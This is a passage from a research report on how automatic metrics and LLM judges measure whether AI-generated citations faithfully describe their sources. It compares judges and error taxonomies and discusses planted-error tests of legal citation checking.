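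φ(*c*, *s*) = 0

φ(the sentence's other cited passages, *s*) = 1

In other words, the passage doesn't support the sentence by itself, and the other passages support it without help.

Suppose a chatbot writes three sentences about the invented case of *Harrow v. Pell*, with four citations.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord owed the tenant damages. | A, which states this | 1 | A: 1 |
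| The tenant had lost furniture worth $900. | B, which states this, and C, which describes the apartment | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| The landlord has appealed. | D, which lists the lawyers | 0 | D: 0 |

Citation recall is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 67%. Citation precision is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 50%.

If B had mentioned only the furniture and C only its value, neither would have supported the second sentence alone, but both would have scored 1 because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported. The formula works less well if C repeats part of what B contains, such as that the tenant lost some furniture. It gives C a 0, because TRUE has no label for partial support. Gao and colleagues told their human annotators to give credit for partial support, which would raise the precision to 75%.

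This partly explains why the metric matched the annotators on 85.1% of the recall verdicts but only 77.6% of the precision verdicts. About a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were relevant according to the annotators.

Citation recall and citation precision don't exactly measure how often a system mischaracterizes sources, because recall also falls when a sentence has no citation, and precision also falls when a system adds a harmless extra source.

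### Choices that change the score

The score depends on how much text the metric treats as one claim. Take the sentence "In 2019, the court held by two votes to one that the landlord owed damages", and suppose the ruling was from 2018 but the rest is correct. A metric that checks whole sentences gives it a 0. One that checks the year, the vote and the holding separately gives it two out of three.

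It isn't always clear what the claim is. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer to a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites sources for the words "novel" and "the choice", but not for "three months", which is what the user wanted to know. A metric that scores each cited phrase separately could give this answer full marks.

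The result also depends on how much of the source the judge receives. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that checking only the beginning of a cited passage makes the share of unsupported claims look several times higher. Human annotators often have more information than the model. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) examined more than 300 wrong verdicts by GPT-3.5 and attributed 26.8% of them to the annotators having seen the whole web page when the model had only an extract.

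Many judges give a score between 0 and 1, so researchers also have to choose a threshold. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) accepts citations that score 0.5 or above, so a half-supported claim passes if the judge gives it 0.5.

Goo and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They had four open models answer scientific questions in three set-ups, and ran five judges on the same answers. The share of citations judged unsupported was three to six times as high with the strictest judge as with the most lenient. Overall, it ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

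Much of the difference came from the strict judges rejecting good citations. On a separate set of human-labeled scientific claims, the strictest judge, an NLI model, accepted only 25% of the supported claims and 3% of the unsupported ones. The most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims but also nearly half of the unsupported ones.

The judges also disagreed about individual citations. On a sample of 300 cited sentences, three judges mostly agreed about which citations were supported. But when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. Two studies could therefore report the same rate of unsupported citations but flag largely different ones.

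Goo and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a statistical method called split conformal prediction. Someone first collects *n* citations that people have judged unsupported and sorts them by the judge's score, from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of the unsupported citations, the checker flags everything that scores no higher than the *k*th citation on the list, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

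With 99 known bad citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. A new bad citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 old ones, so the checker has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. This holds if the new bad citations resemble the old ones.

### How good are the judges?

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at judging citations from the search engine New Bing. This early result was promising but hard to interpret, because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4 and the model was in effect checking its own work. The researchers warned against too much optimism.

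Li and colleagues combined seven sets of human-labeled examples into AttributionBench, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They scored models by macro-F1, which averages performance on the two labels. Even GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task reached only about 80%, when guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 without such training scored 73% on one group of datasets and 79% on the other. In more than 66% of the errors they analyzed, the model missed a detail, such as a number or an event, or failed to draw a simple inference.

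Also in 2024, Tang, Laban and Durrett showed in *MiniCheck* that a judge can be small. They had GPT-4 write realistic factual errors and trained small models to spot them. The best, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

Small judges are still useful, but their accuracy varies widely between datasets. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight metrics on four of AttributionBench's datasets. The table shows three of them. Each figure is the probability that the metric scores a supported claim higher than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

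| Dataset | A standard NLI model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The NLI model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but little better than chance on LFQA, which has long answers. The same model did best on another set of long answers, so length can't be the whole explanation. Nor do all NLI models do poorly on LFQA, since a second one scored 0.72.

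BERTScore, which performed best on LFQA, measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning and does not test entailment. It can do well only if unsupported claims tend to be less similar to their sources than supported claims are to theirs. LFQA may therefore contain few claims that closely resemble a source but misdescribe it.

MiniCheck was the safest choice overall, scoring on average 0.044 below the best metric for each dataset. But choosing the metric with the best average on three datasets and applying it to the fourth gave a result 0.172 below the best. A metric that does well on web searches may therefore not work for checking legal citations.

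An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored more consistently, from 0.73 to 0.92 across the four datasets. It cost about 100 times as much as the small metrics, and 15% of its answers contained no usable score.

Agreement between large models is weak evidence that they are right. When Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims, the two models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83) but matched the human labels only moderately (about 0.47). The models may make the same mistakes. Some of the human labels may also be at fault, because annotators had sometimes seen more of the source.

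Paying more for an LLM judge doesn't clearly help. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources from a long report with deliberate errors. Their F1 scores for recognizing supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were too small to separate the models statistically. A judge that accepted every claim would have scored 0.31. The highest-scoring judge, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about 50 times as much per decision as the cheapest. Six models, including two of the eight tested, proposed the correct labels, although a person reviewed every label.

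### How a wrong description can pass

A source on the right topic can seem to support a claim even when it doesn't. In one of Verma's tests, a court opinion cites a case about Donald Trump's casino bonds for the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway, and justified its verdict with a sentence about context that isn't on that page.

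The threshold method has the same problem. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using passages from elsewhere in the same scientific paper, which were easy to reject and received an average support score of 0.20 from the judge. The judge gave an average of 0.50 to unsupported claims from a harder dataset, in which the source was on topic but didn't establish the claim. A threshold that caught 90% of the easy errors caught only 37% of the hard ones. Setting the threshold with harder examples would restore the guarantee, but the checker would then flag more good citations.

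A dropped qualifier changes even less of the text. Suppose a statute requires landlords to give notice before changing the locks "unless the tenant has abandoned the apartment", and a brief cites it for the rule that landlords must give notice before changing the locks. Every word of the claim is in the statute. A perfect judge would notice the missing exception, but models often overlooked this kind of detail in Li and colleagues' analysis.

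Sometimes the text that supports or undermines a claim is outside the passage being checked. Suppose page 12 of an opinion says that a landlord owes damages, and page 14 says that this applies even after the lease ends. A metric given only page 12 will reject an accurate claim that the landlord owes damages after the lease ends. If page 14 instead limits the rule to apartments, the metric will wrongly accept a brief that applies it to shops. Supplying the whole opinion would help in both cases, but the metric would then miss wrong page numbers.

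A short passage can also omit whose view it states. Courts usually summarize each side's arguments before they decide. Suppose the majority in *Harrow* writes: "The landlord's position is simple. The lease had ended. A landlord may then change the locks without notice." If the program cuts the text after the first sentence, the next passage reads like the court's own statement of the law, and an NLI model would probably find that it entails the landlord's rule.

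Copying a source doesn't prevent this kind of error, though it gets very high citation scores. When Gao and colleagues had a program answer each question by repeating the top search result and citing it, the program scored 99.4% on both citation measures. ALCE's separate measures of fluency and correctness expose this trick, but copying the dissent in *Harrow* could get equally high citation scores.

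Legal analogy causes the opposite problem. A tenant whose landlord has cut off the heating might cite *Harrow* to argue that landlords can't force people out without notice. The opinion is about locks and never mentions heating, so it doesn't entail anything about this tenant's case. A strict judge would reject the citation, although a court might find the comparison persuasive. As Verma notes, legal support can depend on analogy, precedent or the scope of a holding. Researchers could instruct the judge to accept reasonable analogies, but it would then be more likely to accept a brief that applies *Harrow* too broadly.

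### One penalty for every error

Even if the entailment model never made a mistake, a strict yes/no metric would not measure how serious each error is. Suppose two answers each make ten claims about court opinions and get nine right. The first answer's error is to say that the court in *Harrow* ruled for the landlord, when it ruled against the landlord. The second answer's error is to describe the damages in *Harrow* as "substantial", when the opinion says only "damages". Both answers score 90%. If the second answer had contained two such exaggerations, it would have scored 80% and ranked below the one that reversed the holding.

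Medical researchers avoid this by counting major and minor quotation errors separately. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) go further in *CiteEval* and argue that support is a poor proxy for citation quality. In one of their examples, an answer about Newton's first law cites the script of a science-fiction film for the concept of inertia. A yes/no metric gives this citation full marks because the script does support the sentence, but a physics book would have been a better source. Such a metric can also score a citation too low, because a passage that supports half of a sentence gets no credit even if nothing better was available.

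They also object that metrics penalize sentences that don't need a citation, such as those that only repeat the user's question or draw a conclusion from the previous sentence. Their annotators found that 13% of statements in a set of AI-written answers did not come from the retrieved sources at all.

For the other statements, the annotators compared the citations with every passage the system had retrieved and rated them from 1 to 5. They gave 62% of statements the top rating and 10% the lowest. The other 28% were in between and would have to be rounded up or down to fit a yes/no label.

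An automatic version of this method, using GPT-4o, correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings of individual statements. Gao and colleagues' citation recall correlated at 0.41. GPT-4o is a stronger model than TRUE, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, since the best of the older metrics to use GPT-4o reached 0.61. The comparison still gives *CiteEval* an advantage, because the annotators followed guidelines based on the same principles as the new metric.

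A rating from 1 to 5 can distinguish a reversed holding from a small exaggeration, but these ratings also reflect redundant citations and unreliable sources. A 3 could mean that the answer slightly misdescribed its source, or that it described the source perfectly and cited a second one it didn't need. Anyone studying mischaracterization would have to rate the accuracy of the description separately.

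### Support and reliance

A citation can be correct even if the model never used the source. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two documents. One states that the capital is Berlin, and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model might take the answer from the first document and cite it. Or it might answer from its training and then look for a document that mentions Berlin. If it then cites the first document, the citation is correct but, in their terms, not "faithful", because the document wasn't used to produce the answer. If it cites the second, the citation is incorrect.

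An entailment metric should flag the citation to the nightlife document. It can't show whether a model that cited the right document relied on it, because the answer and the citation look the same either way.

To test for this, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted them onto the end of other documents. Then they asked the same questions again. When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, how often it cited the altered document depended on what kind of document it was:

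| Altered document | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

This suggests that the model often matched words when it chose its citations. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, and ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases. The paper's summary therefore goes beyond what the test measured when it presents the figure as a share of citations that lack faithfulness. The test also covered only one model, and the researchers acknowledge that adding text might have changed how the model produced its answers.

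An unfaithful citation can still describe its source accurately. A lawyer who knows a rule and then finds a case that states it has cited the case properly. Still, adding citations after writing the answer may make misdescription more likely. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer one set of questions without any documents, then used a search program to attach the closest passage to each sentence. The answers were nearly as accurate as when ChatGPT had read the passages first, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Many of the sentences were true but didn't resemble any of the available passages.

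### The case for a simple score

Yes/no metrics are popular largely because the alternatives are expensive. Li and colleagues put human labeling at about $15 an hour for around 15 examples, or about a dollar each. At that price, labeling the 2.2 million citations in the *GhostCite* audit would cost about $2.2 million. Legal opinions would probably cost more per label because they take longer to read than web pages. A small NLI model can do the labeling on an ordinary research computer.

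The results are also easy to reproduce, because a fixed model with a fixed threshold gives the same verdict every time. Ding and colleagues note that an LLM judge may not. Gao and colleagues built ALCE partly because earlier studies had relied on human evaluation and commercial search engines, which made their results hard to compare.

A metric that misjudges many individual citations may still rank systems correctly. In Gao and colleagues' human evaluation, ALCE ranked three systems in the same order as the annotators did on both sets of questions. For two systems, its citation recall was within two percentage points of the human figure. The third system wrote four answers to each question and kept the one that ALCE scored highest for citation recall, and ALCE overrated this system's recall by three to five points. Developers who use a metric to train or select systems should therefore expect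 it to overrate those systems.

Ding and colleagues did not test whether switching metrics would change the ranking of whole systems. Their results, like those of Goo and colleagues, give more reason to doubt a single rate quoted as a fact about a system than a comparison of two systems using the same judge. Goo and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare rates from different studies unless both studies name the same judge and procedure.

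Even comparing scores from the same judge can mislead if the kinds of errors change. For example, an update that removed ten small exaggerations but introduced five reversed holdings would raise the score.

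## What kinds of misdescription can be told apart?

Several research teams have replaced the yes/no verdict with a list of error types. The lists come from science and medicine, and they overlap less than one might expect. One team collected errors from published papers, another wrote its own errors, and a third had a language model grade chatbot answers.

### Errors in published papers

In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) examined 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited biomedical articles. Five life-science students compared each citing paragraph with the full text of the cited article and gave the citation one of eight labels.

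| Label | Meaning | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The article supports the claim | 1,863 | 60.8% |
| Contradict (major) | The claim conflicts with a statement in the article | 92 | 3.0% |
| Not substantiate (major) | The article is relevant but doesn't support everything in the claim | 243 | 7.9% |
| Irrelevant (major) | Nothing in the article bears on the claim | 217 | 7.1% |
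| Oversimplify (minor) | The claim simplifies or generalizes too much | 111 | 3.6% |
| Misquote (minor) | A number or percentage is wrong | 38 | 1.2% |
| Indirect (minor) | The article took the information from another source | 82 | 2.7% |
| Etiquette (minor) | It is unclear what the citation refers to | 417 | 13.6% |

The errors are listed in order of priority, so if a citation had two, the students were supposed to record the one higher on the list.

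The total error rate, 39.2%, is more than twice the 16.9% that Baethge and Jergas found by pooling medical studies. Much of the difference comes from "etiquette", a category that Sarol and colleagues introduced. It often applies when an author cites several references for one sentence, as in "[2–5]", and a reader can't tell what each one is for. That is bad practice, but it doesn't misdescribe the sources. Without the etiquette and indirect errors, the rate falls to 22.9%.

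The major error rate of 18.0% is also more than twice the 8.0% in the pooled studies. One reason may be that "not substantiate" covers claims that the article supports only in part. The sample is also unusual because the team picked papers that cited the same article several times.

The students often disagreed about the labels. Their average kappa was 0.18 on the first ten articles and 0.31 on the next twenty. They settled many disagreements by discussion, and one of them reviewed the whole collection at the end, so the final labels should be more consistent than the initial ones.

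Sarol and colleagues single out the labels "oversimplify" and "not substantiate" as hard to tell apart. Suppose an article reports that exercise helped people with mild insomnia, and a later paper cites it for the claim that exercise improves sleep. Careful readers could reasonably choose either label. But "oversimplify" counts as a minor error and "not substantiate" as a major one, so the number of major errors depends on which label they choose.

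The team dropped most of these distinctions when it trained models to find the errors, because the models performed poorly on them in early tests. It merged five of the error labels into one "not accurate" group. Etiquette errors make up 417 of the 901 citations in that group, so a model trained on it learns partly to recognize vague references.

### Errors written for a test

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, instead wrote the errors themselves. Their dataset, VeriCite, has 1,453 citations, mostly to papers on machine learning. Each one pairs a sentence with a passage from the cited paper. In 504, the passage supports the sentence, and the other 949 contain an error from one of nine categories.

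Two researchers drafted the categories by each distorting 20 citations and comparing the results. They then revised the list using earlier schemes, including the one by Sarol and colleagues. For one part of the dataset, they labeled distorted sentences from an existing collection, SciCiteVal. For the other part, the annotators took questions and answers about research papers, rewrote each answer as an accurate citation, altered it to fit one of the categories, and explained what they had done.

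The team also looked for the same errors in published work, and found an example for every category except "other".

| Category | Meaning | Number in VeriCite | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | Nothing in the source supports the claim | 431 | An article about moth pheromones, cited in a paper on electronic devices |
| Entity Error | A name, term or other detail is wrong | 116 | A paper blames diabetic macular oedema for blindness, but the source blames diabetic retinopathy |
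| Opposite | The claim reverses the source | 92 | A paper reports that a protein was absent from the guts of mice, but the source found it there, mostly in the colon |
| Numeric Error | A number is wrong | 85 | A paper gives 32% for the patients lost before treatment, but the source gives 23% |
| Over-Generalization | The claim is broader than the finding | 74 | A study of concrete, cited in a sentence about how science and technology affect health and life |
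| Over-Specific | The claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | A paper describes three focus groups as a recommended number |
| Tortured Phrase | A strange phrase replaces a standard term | 47 | "Device getting to know" instead of "machine learning" |
| Partial Evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | 25 | A study cited for the link between body weight and several diseases, including cancer, which it didn't examine |
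| Other | None of the above | 18 | None |

Some of these are not really misdescriptions. The moth article picked up thousands of irrelevant citations because of a fault in the DOI system, which gives papers permanent links. The authors who seemed to cite it presumably meant to cite something else. A tortured phrase is bad writing and often a sign of paraphrasing software, but a reader who works out that "device getting to know" means "machine learning" won't be misled about the source.

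The boundaries between categories can also be unclear. "Entity error" covers changes to names, places and institutions, but also to any noun, verb or adverb, and it is hard to distort a sentence without changing one of those. In one of the team's examples, a source discusses sentiment analysis on Twitter and the citation extends this to all social media. The team classifies this as over-generalization, although it changes a noun phrase and so could also count as an entity error.

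To measure agreement, two annotators independently labeled 15 of the SciCiteVal sentences and reached a kappa of 0.763. They also relabeled 49 of each other's distorted sentences without seeing the intended category. The kappa there was 0.634, which implies that they chose a different category about three times in ten. A machine-learning expert then checked the labels they had agreed on, and confirmed all of them in the sample of 49 and 83.3% in the sample of 15, probably 10 out of 12.

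These kappas are much higher than the 0.31 that Sarol's students reached, but the task was easier. The annotators read a short passage instead of a whole article, and someone had designed each error to fit a category.

### Noticing an error and naming it

Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave eight language models the sentence, the passage and the definitions, and asked them to choose one of ten labels: the nine errors or "correct". They scored each label with a measure called F1:

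F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the "opposite" label, precision is the share of citations a model labeled "opposite" that really were "opposite" errors, and recall is the share of real "opposite" errors that the model labeled correctly. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all ten labels.

Because macro-F1 weights every label equally, rare labels have a large effect on it. Qwen-3.5 had the highest macro-F1, 60 out of 100, with scores of 0.97 on "no evidence" and 0.06 on "other". Leaving out "other", which covers only 18 citations, would raise its macro-F1 to about 67. The same model chose the right label for almost 80% of all citations.

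When the models could reason before answering, their macro-F1 ranged from 47 to 60. The team then merged the nine error labels into one and rescored the same answers, so a model got credit even if it called an "opposite" error a "numeric error". The reported scores on this binary measure ranged from 91.8 to 96.7. The models seem to be much better at noticing that a citation is wrong than at identifying the type of error.

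The binary scores probably overstate how well the models would do in practice. The models received the relevant passage, while someone checking a real citation has to find it first, often in a long paper. Many of the test errors were also more obvious than most real misdescriptions. Of the 949 errors, 431 (45%) belong to "no evidence", the easiest category, on which every model had an F1 of at least 0.92.

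The binary scores also conflict with other figures in the paper. Merging the error labels doesn't affect the "correct" label, on which the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. The binary macro-F1 is the average of that score and the score for "incorrect", which can't exceed 1. Each model's maximum binary score is therefore between 89 and 93 out of 100, and all eight reported scores are above that maximum. The scores for the ten labels do average out to the reported ten-label results, so the mistake is probably in the binary figures. Recalculating those from the scores for "correct" gives a range of roughly 80 to 90, which is still far above the ten-label scores, so the correction doesn't change the main finding.

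Some of the models' wrong answers depend on what counts as an error. In one case, a source reported 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one, and the citation claimed the new one had 300 more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the true difference, 278, and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. Qwen-3.6-Plus noticed the phrase "device learning" in another citation but dismissed it as a minor typo. Many people would agree with both models.

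In another case, the source passage described training data for an "intent classifier", a program that works out what a user wants. The citation mentioned "user questions", which the passage didn't. The annotators labeled the citation correct because they thought the passage implied user questions. Three models also classified it as correct, and the other five classified it as an error.

### From "fabricated" to "supported"

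Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, grade citations on a five-point scale, unlike VeriCite, whose categories have no order. In March and April 2026, they asked ten models that search the web 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They retrieved the cited pages for 63% of the citations and, after removing unusable ones, had 761,495 to grade. The model GPT-4o mini compared each citation with its page.

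| Score | Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
| 4 | Amplified | The claim is more certain or broader than the page justifies | 7.1% |
| 3 | Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2 | Misattributed | The page has related content but doesn't make the claim in that context | 6.1% |
| 1 | Fabricated | The claim isn't on the page | 24.5% |

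"Fabricated" has a different meaning here than in the rest of this report. These are mischaracterizations, because the page is real but doesn't contain the claim.

Seo and colleagues count scores of 1 and 2 as failures, which gives a rate of 30.6%. They grade the suitability of the source separately from fidelity, while the *CiteEval* ratings combine the two. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 accurately reported a fitness company's blog on exercising after giving blood. It got full marks for fidelity and the lowest mark for its choice of medical source.

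To check the judge, three people labeled 200 citations, including extra examples of the rarer labels. The judge agreed closely with their majority label (a kappa of 0.858), and the three people also agreed closely with each other. This is good evidence that the judge applied the definitions as intended, though the sample had only about 20 citations for each of the three middle labels.

The definitions can be too strict. One of the paper's examples of fabrication is GPT-5's statement that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, which cites a page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The page doesn't contain that percentage, but it estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths. That is a death rate of 0.6%, so GPT-5 was right. Under the "according to" test, this figure would be attributable, just as George Harrison's age was.

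Comparisons between companies are also uncertain, because the researchers extracted the text to be graded in different ways:

| Company | Failure rate | Text that the judge compared with the page |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | A field called "cited_text" |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | The two sentences before the citation |
| Google | 31.9% | The passage that Google's software links to the source |
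| xAI | 41.6% | The two sentences before the citation |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | The two sentences before the citation |

In Anthropic's software, "cited_text" normally contains an extract from the source, not the model's own words. If the researchers graded that field, they were partly comparing pages with themselves, and Anthropic's low rate would be weak evidence of how well its models describe sources. The blood-donation example fits this explanation, since the graded sentence is almost identical to one on the blog. For other companies, taking two sentences could make the rate too high if the model cited the source for only the second.

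### Is a contradiction better than a tangent?

The scale scores a citation higher when the source contradicts the claim than when the source is only loosely related to it. Suppose a web page warns against taking a drug during pregnancy. One chatbot cites the page and says the drug is safe in pregnancy. Another correctly says the drug comes in 200-milligram tablets, but cites the same page, which doesn't mention tablets. The first citation passes with a score of 3, while the second fails with a score of 1.

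Seo and colleagues chose this order with a user who checks the source in mind. If she opens the page, she will find the passage on pregnancy and see that the chatbot got it backwards. She won't find anything about tablets, so she can't confirm or correct that claim. This order sensibly measures how easily users can verify an answer. But they begin the paper by noting that users rarely open the cited pages, and a user who doesn't is in much more danger from the first chatbot.

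Ranking by harm would put contradictions at the bottom of the scale, as Sarol and colleagues do in their priority list. Claims that are missing from the source are harder to place, because their harm depends on whether they are true. In another of the paper's examples, a Grok model correctly described the structure of an image-recognition system but cited a tutorial that didn't contain the details. The judge labeled this "fabricated", although a reader who believed it would have learned something true.

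Exaggerations can also do more harm than their place on these lists suggests. Sarol and colleagues mention a 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on the risk of addiction to narcotics, and a later analysis suggested that inaccurate citations of it may have contributed to the American opioid epidemic. Critics usually complain that authors citing the letter applied its finding about hospital patients to patients in general. If they are right, the error would probably count as "oversimplify", a minor error in Sarol's scheme.

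The order makes little difference to the overall rate in *Verified Misguidance*, because the judge found few contradictions. Counting them as failures would raise the rate from 30.6% to 31.7%. Counting exaggerations too would raise it to 38.8%.

The low figure for contradictions depends on a narrow definition. At one point the paper describes "contradicted" as including answers that drop the caution from a source's claim, but the judge's instructions label these "amplified" and reserve "contradicted" for claims that the source opposes.

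### When a narrower claim is an error

VeriCite treats some claims as errors even though they follow from the source. Suppose a study finds that a translation method works in all twelve languages it tested, including German, and a later paper cites it for the claim that the method works in German. The claim follows from the study, so a perfect entailment model would accept it. But VeriCite would classify it as "over-specific", which it defines as presenting a general finding as a restricted one.

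This is arguably an error because readers infer more than the words state. Someone who reads only that the method works in German may assume that it failed in other languages, or that nobody tried them. VeriCite gives a similar example, in which a source lists several variables and the distorted citation leaves out some of them, including age and income. The shorter list is true, but it misleads anyone who takes it to be complete.

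The schemes classify such cases differently. *Verified Misguidance* instructs its judge to accept an answer that reports one valid aspect of a source, so the judge would probably mark the German claim as supported. The models may have done badly on VeriCite's "over-specific" label, with F1 scores from 0.17 to 0.52, partly because a model that checks only whether the claim follows from the passage will often answer "correct".

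A narrower claim doesn't always follow from a broader one. A drug that helps patients on average may not help patients over 80, so a paper that cites the average result as evidence that the drug helps them claims more than its source supports.

In law, flagging claims for being narrower than their sources would cause many false alarms, because lawyers cite general rules to apply them to particular cases. If a statute requires all landlords to give notice before changing the locks, a lawyer can properly cite it for the claim that the landlord of a bakery must give notice.

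### The focus-group study

VeriCite's published example of "over-specific" is a different kind of error. In *What about N?*, Carlsen and Glenton (2011) looked at 220 papers to study how health researchers use focus groups, which are guided group discussions. They found that the number of groups ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5, and that most authors didn't explain their choice. Carlsen and Glenton suggested that this might reflect a lack of clear guidance on the right number, but they didn't offer any themselves.

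An earlier study by Carlsen and Glenton described common sample sizes without recommending them, but other researchers cited it as a recommendation. One paper justified holding three focus groups by calling this "a number recommended in recently published studies". In *When "Normal" Becomes Normative* (2019), Carlsen and Glenton assessed 205 articles that referred to their study and found that 50.7% had used its description of common practice to justify their own sample size. The figure covers only one study, which they investigated because they had noticed the problem, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

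The citation is wrong because it turns a description of what researchers do into advice about what they should do, not because it is too narrow. Under VeriCite's definitions, "no evidence" would fit at least as well, since the 2011 study doesn't recommend any number.

The error resembles presenting a dictum as a holding, or the dissent in *Harrow* as the court's decision. In each case, the source may contain what the citation attributes to it, but the citation gives it authority it didn't have. None of the three schemes has a label for this error, although it is one of the most important in law. They also have no label for false quotations, which made up most of the errors in *Noland*. Sarol's scheme does include "Misquote", but that label covers only numbers.

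### Matching the schemes

Other schemes make distinctions that these three miss. Wuehrl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, compared 800 pairs of findings, each with one from a scientific paper and one from a news story or tweet about it. They recorded changes in causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. VeriCite has no obvious category for changes in causality, such as a citation that presents a correlation as a cause.

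*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) separates misunderstanding a paper from mixing up the contents of two papers. A checker who has only the cited paper might mistake the second error for "no evidence."

*HalluPeer* (2026), a test of errors in peer reviews, also has categories for numbers, entities and overgeneralization. Before inserting an error, its designers check which kinds a sentence could contain, since only a sentence with a number can have a numeric error. This is also true of real citations, so a field whose papers are full of statistics will probably have more numeric errors than one whose papers aren't, even if its authors are equally careful.

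The table gives the closest match for each kind of error. The matches are approximate, and several depend on how an annotator reads the definitions.

| What is wrong | Sarol and colleagues | Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source holds the opposite | Contradict | Opposite | Contradicted |
| The source is about something else | Irrelevant | No Evidence | Fabricated |
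| The source is on topic but lacks the claim | Not substantiate | No Evidence | Fabricated or Misattributed |
| The source supports only part of the claim | Not substantiate | Partial Evidence | Depends on which part is the main claim |
| The claim is broader than the source | Oversimplify | Over-Generalization | Amplified |
| The claim is more certain than the source | Oversimplify, perhaps | No clear match | Amplified |
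| The claim is narrower than the source | No label | Over-Specific | Usually Supported |
| A number is wrong | Misquote | Numeric Error | No specific label |
| A name or term is wrong | No specific label | Entity Error | No specific label |
| The source took the claim from elsewhere | Indirect | Correct | Supported |
| It is unclear what the citation is for | Etiquette | No label | No label |
| The wording is strange but the meaning survives | No label | Tortured Phrase | Supported |
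| The quoted words aren't in the source | No label | No label | No label |
| A description, dictum or dissent is given too much authority | No label | No clear match | No clear match |

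## How well do models detect misdescribed sources, and what does that do to a measured rate?

Many published error rates for AI systems rely on a language model to judge the citations, because nobody has time to read hundreds of thousands of cited sources. To test those judgments, researchers need citations they already know are right or wrong. Collections of natural errors, such as Charlotin's, make a poor test because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Researchers therefore take citations they assume are correct, introduce errors into some of them, and count how many the model flags.

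### Three ways to damage a citation

Verma planted errors in two collections of American legal texts. CLERC, a set of court opinions, supplied 2,064 case citations that directly support a claim, and BriefMe, a set of Supreme Court briefs, supplied 442.

| Level | What Verma changed |
|---|---|
| Easy | Replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document |
| Medium | Replaced it with another case cited earlier in the same document |
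| Hard | Kept the case and changed only the page number |

BriefMe leaves out the paragraphs before each citation, so the medium level covers only opinions. The hard level requires a citation with a pinpoint page, and at most 145 of the citations from briefs have one.

For each citation, the model received the paragraph, with the citation marked, and the text of either the cited page or, if the citation gave no page, the whole opinion. It then had to answer yes or no to whether the citation was "on point" and explain why. Verma tested thirteen models in fourteen configurations, because GPT-5.4 ran both with and without extended reasoning.

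All fourteen models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, 74% to 93% of the cases from the same document, 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions, and 52% to 83% of the wrong pages in briefs. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Easy, opinions | Medium, opinions | Hard, opinions | Hard, briefs | False positive rate, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 34.9% |
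| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 64.0% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 82.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 54.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 11.0% |

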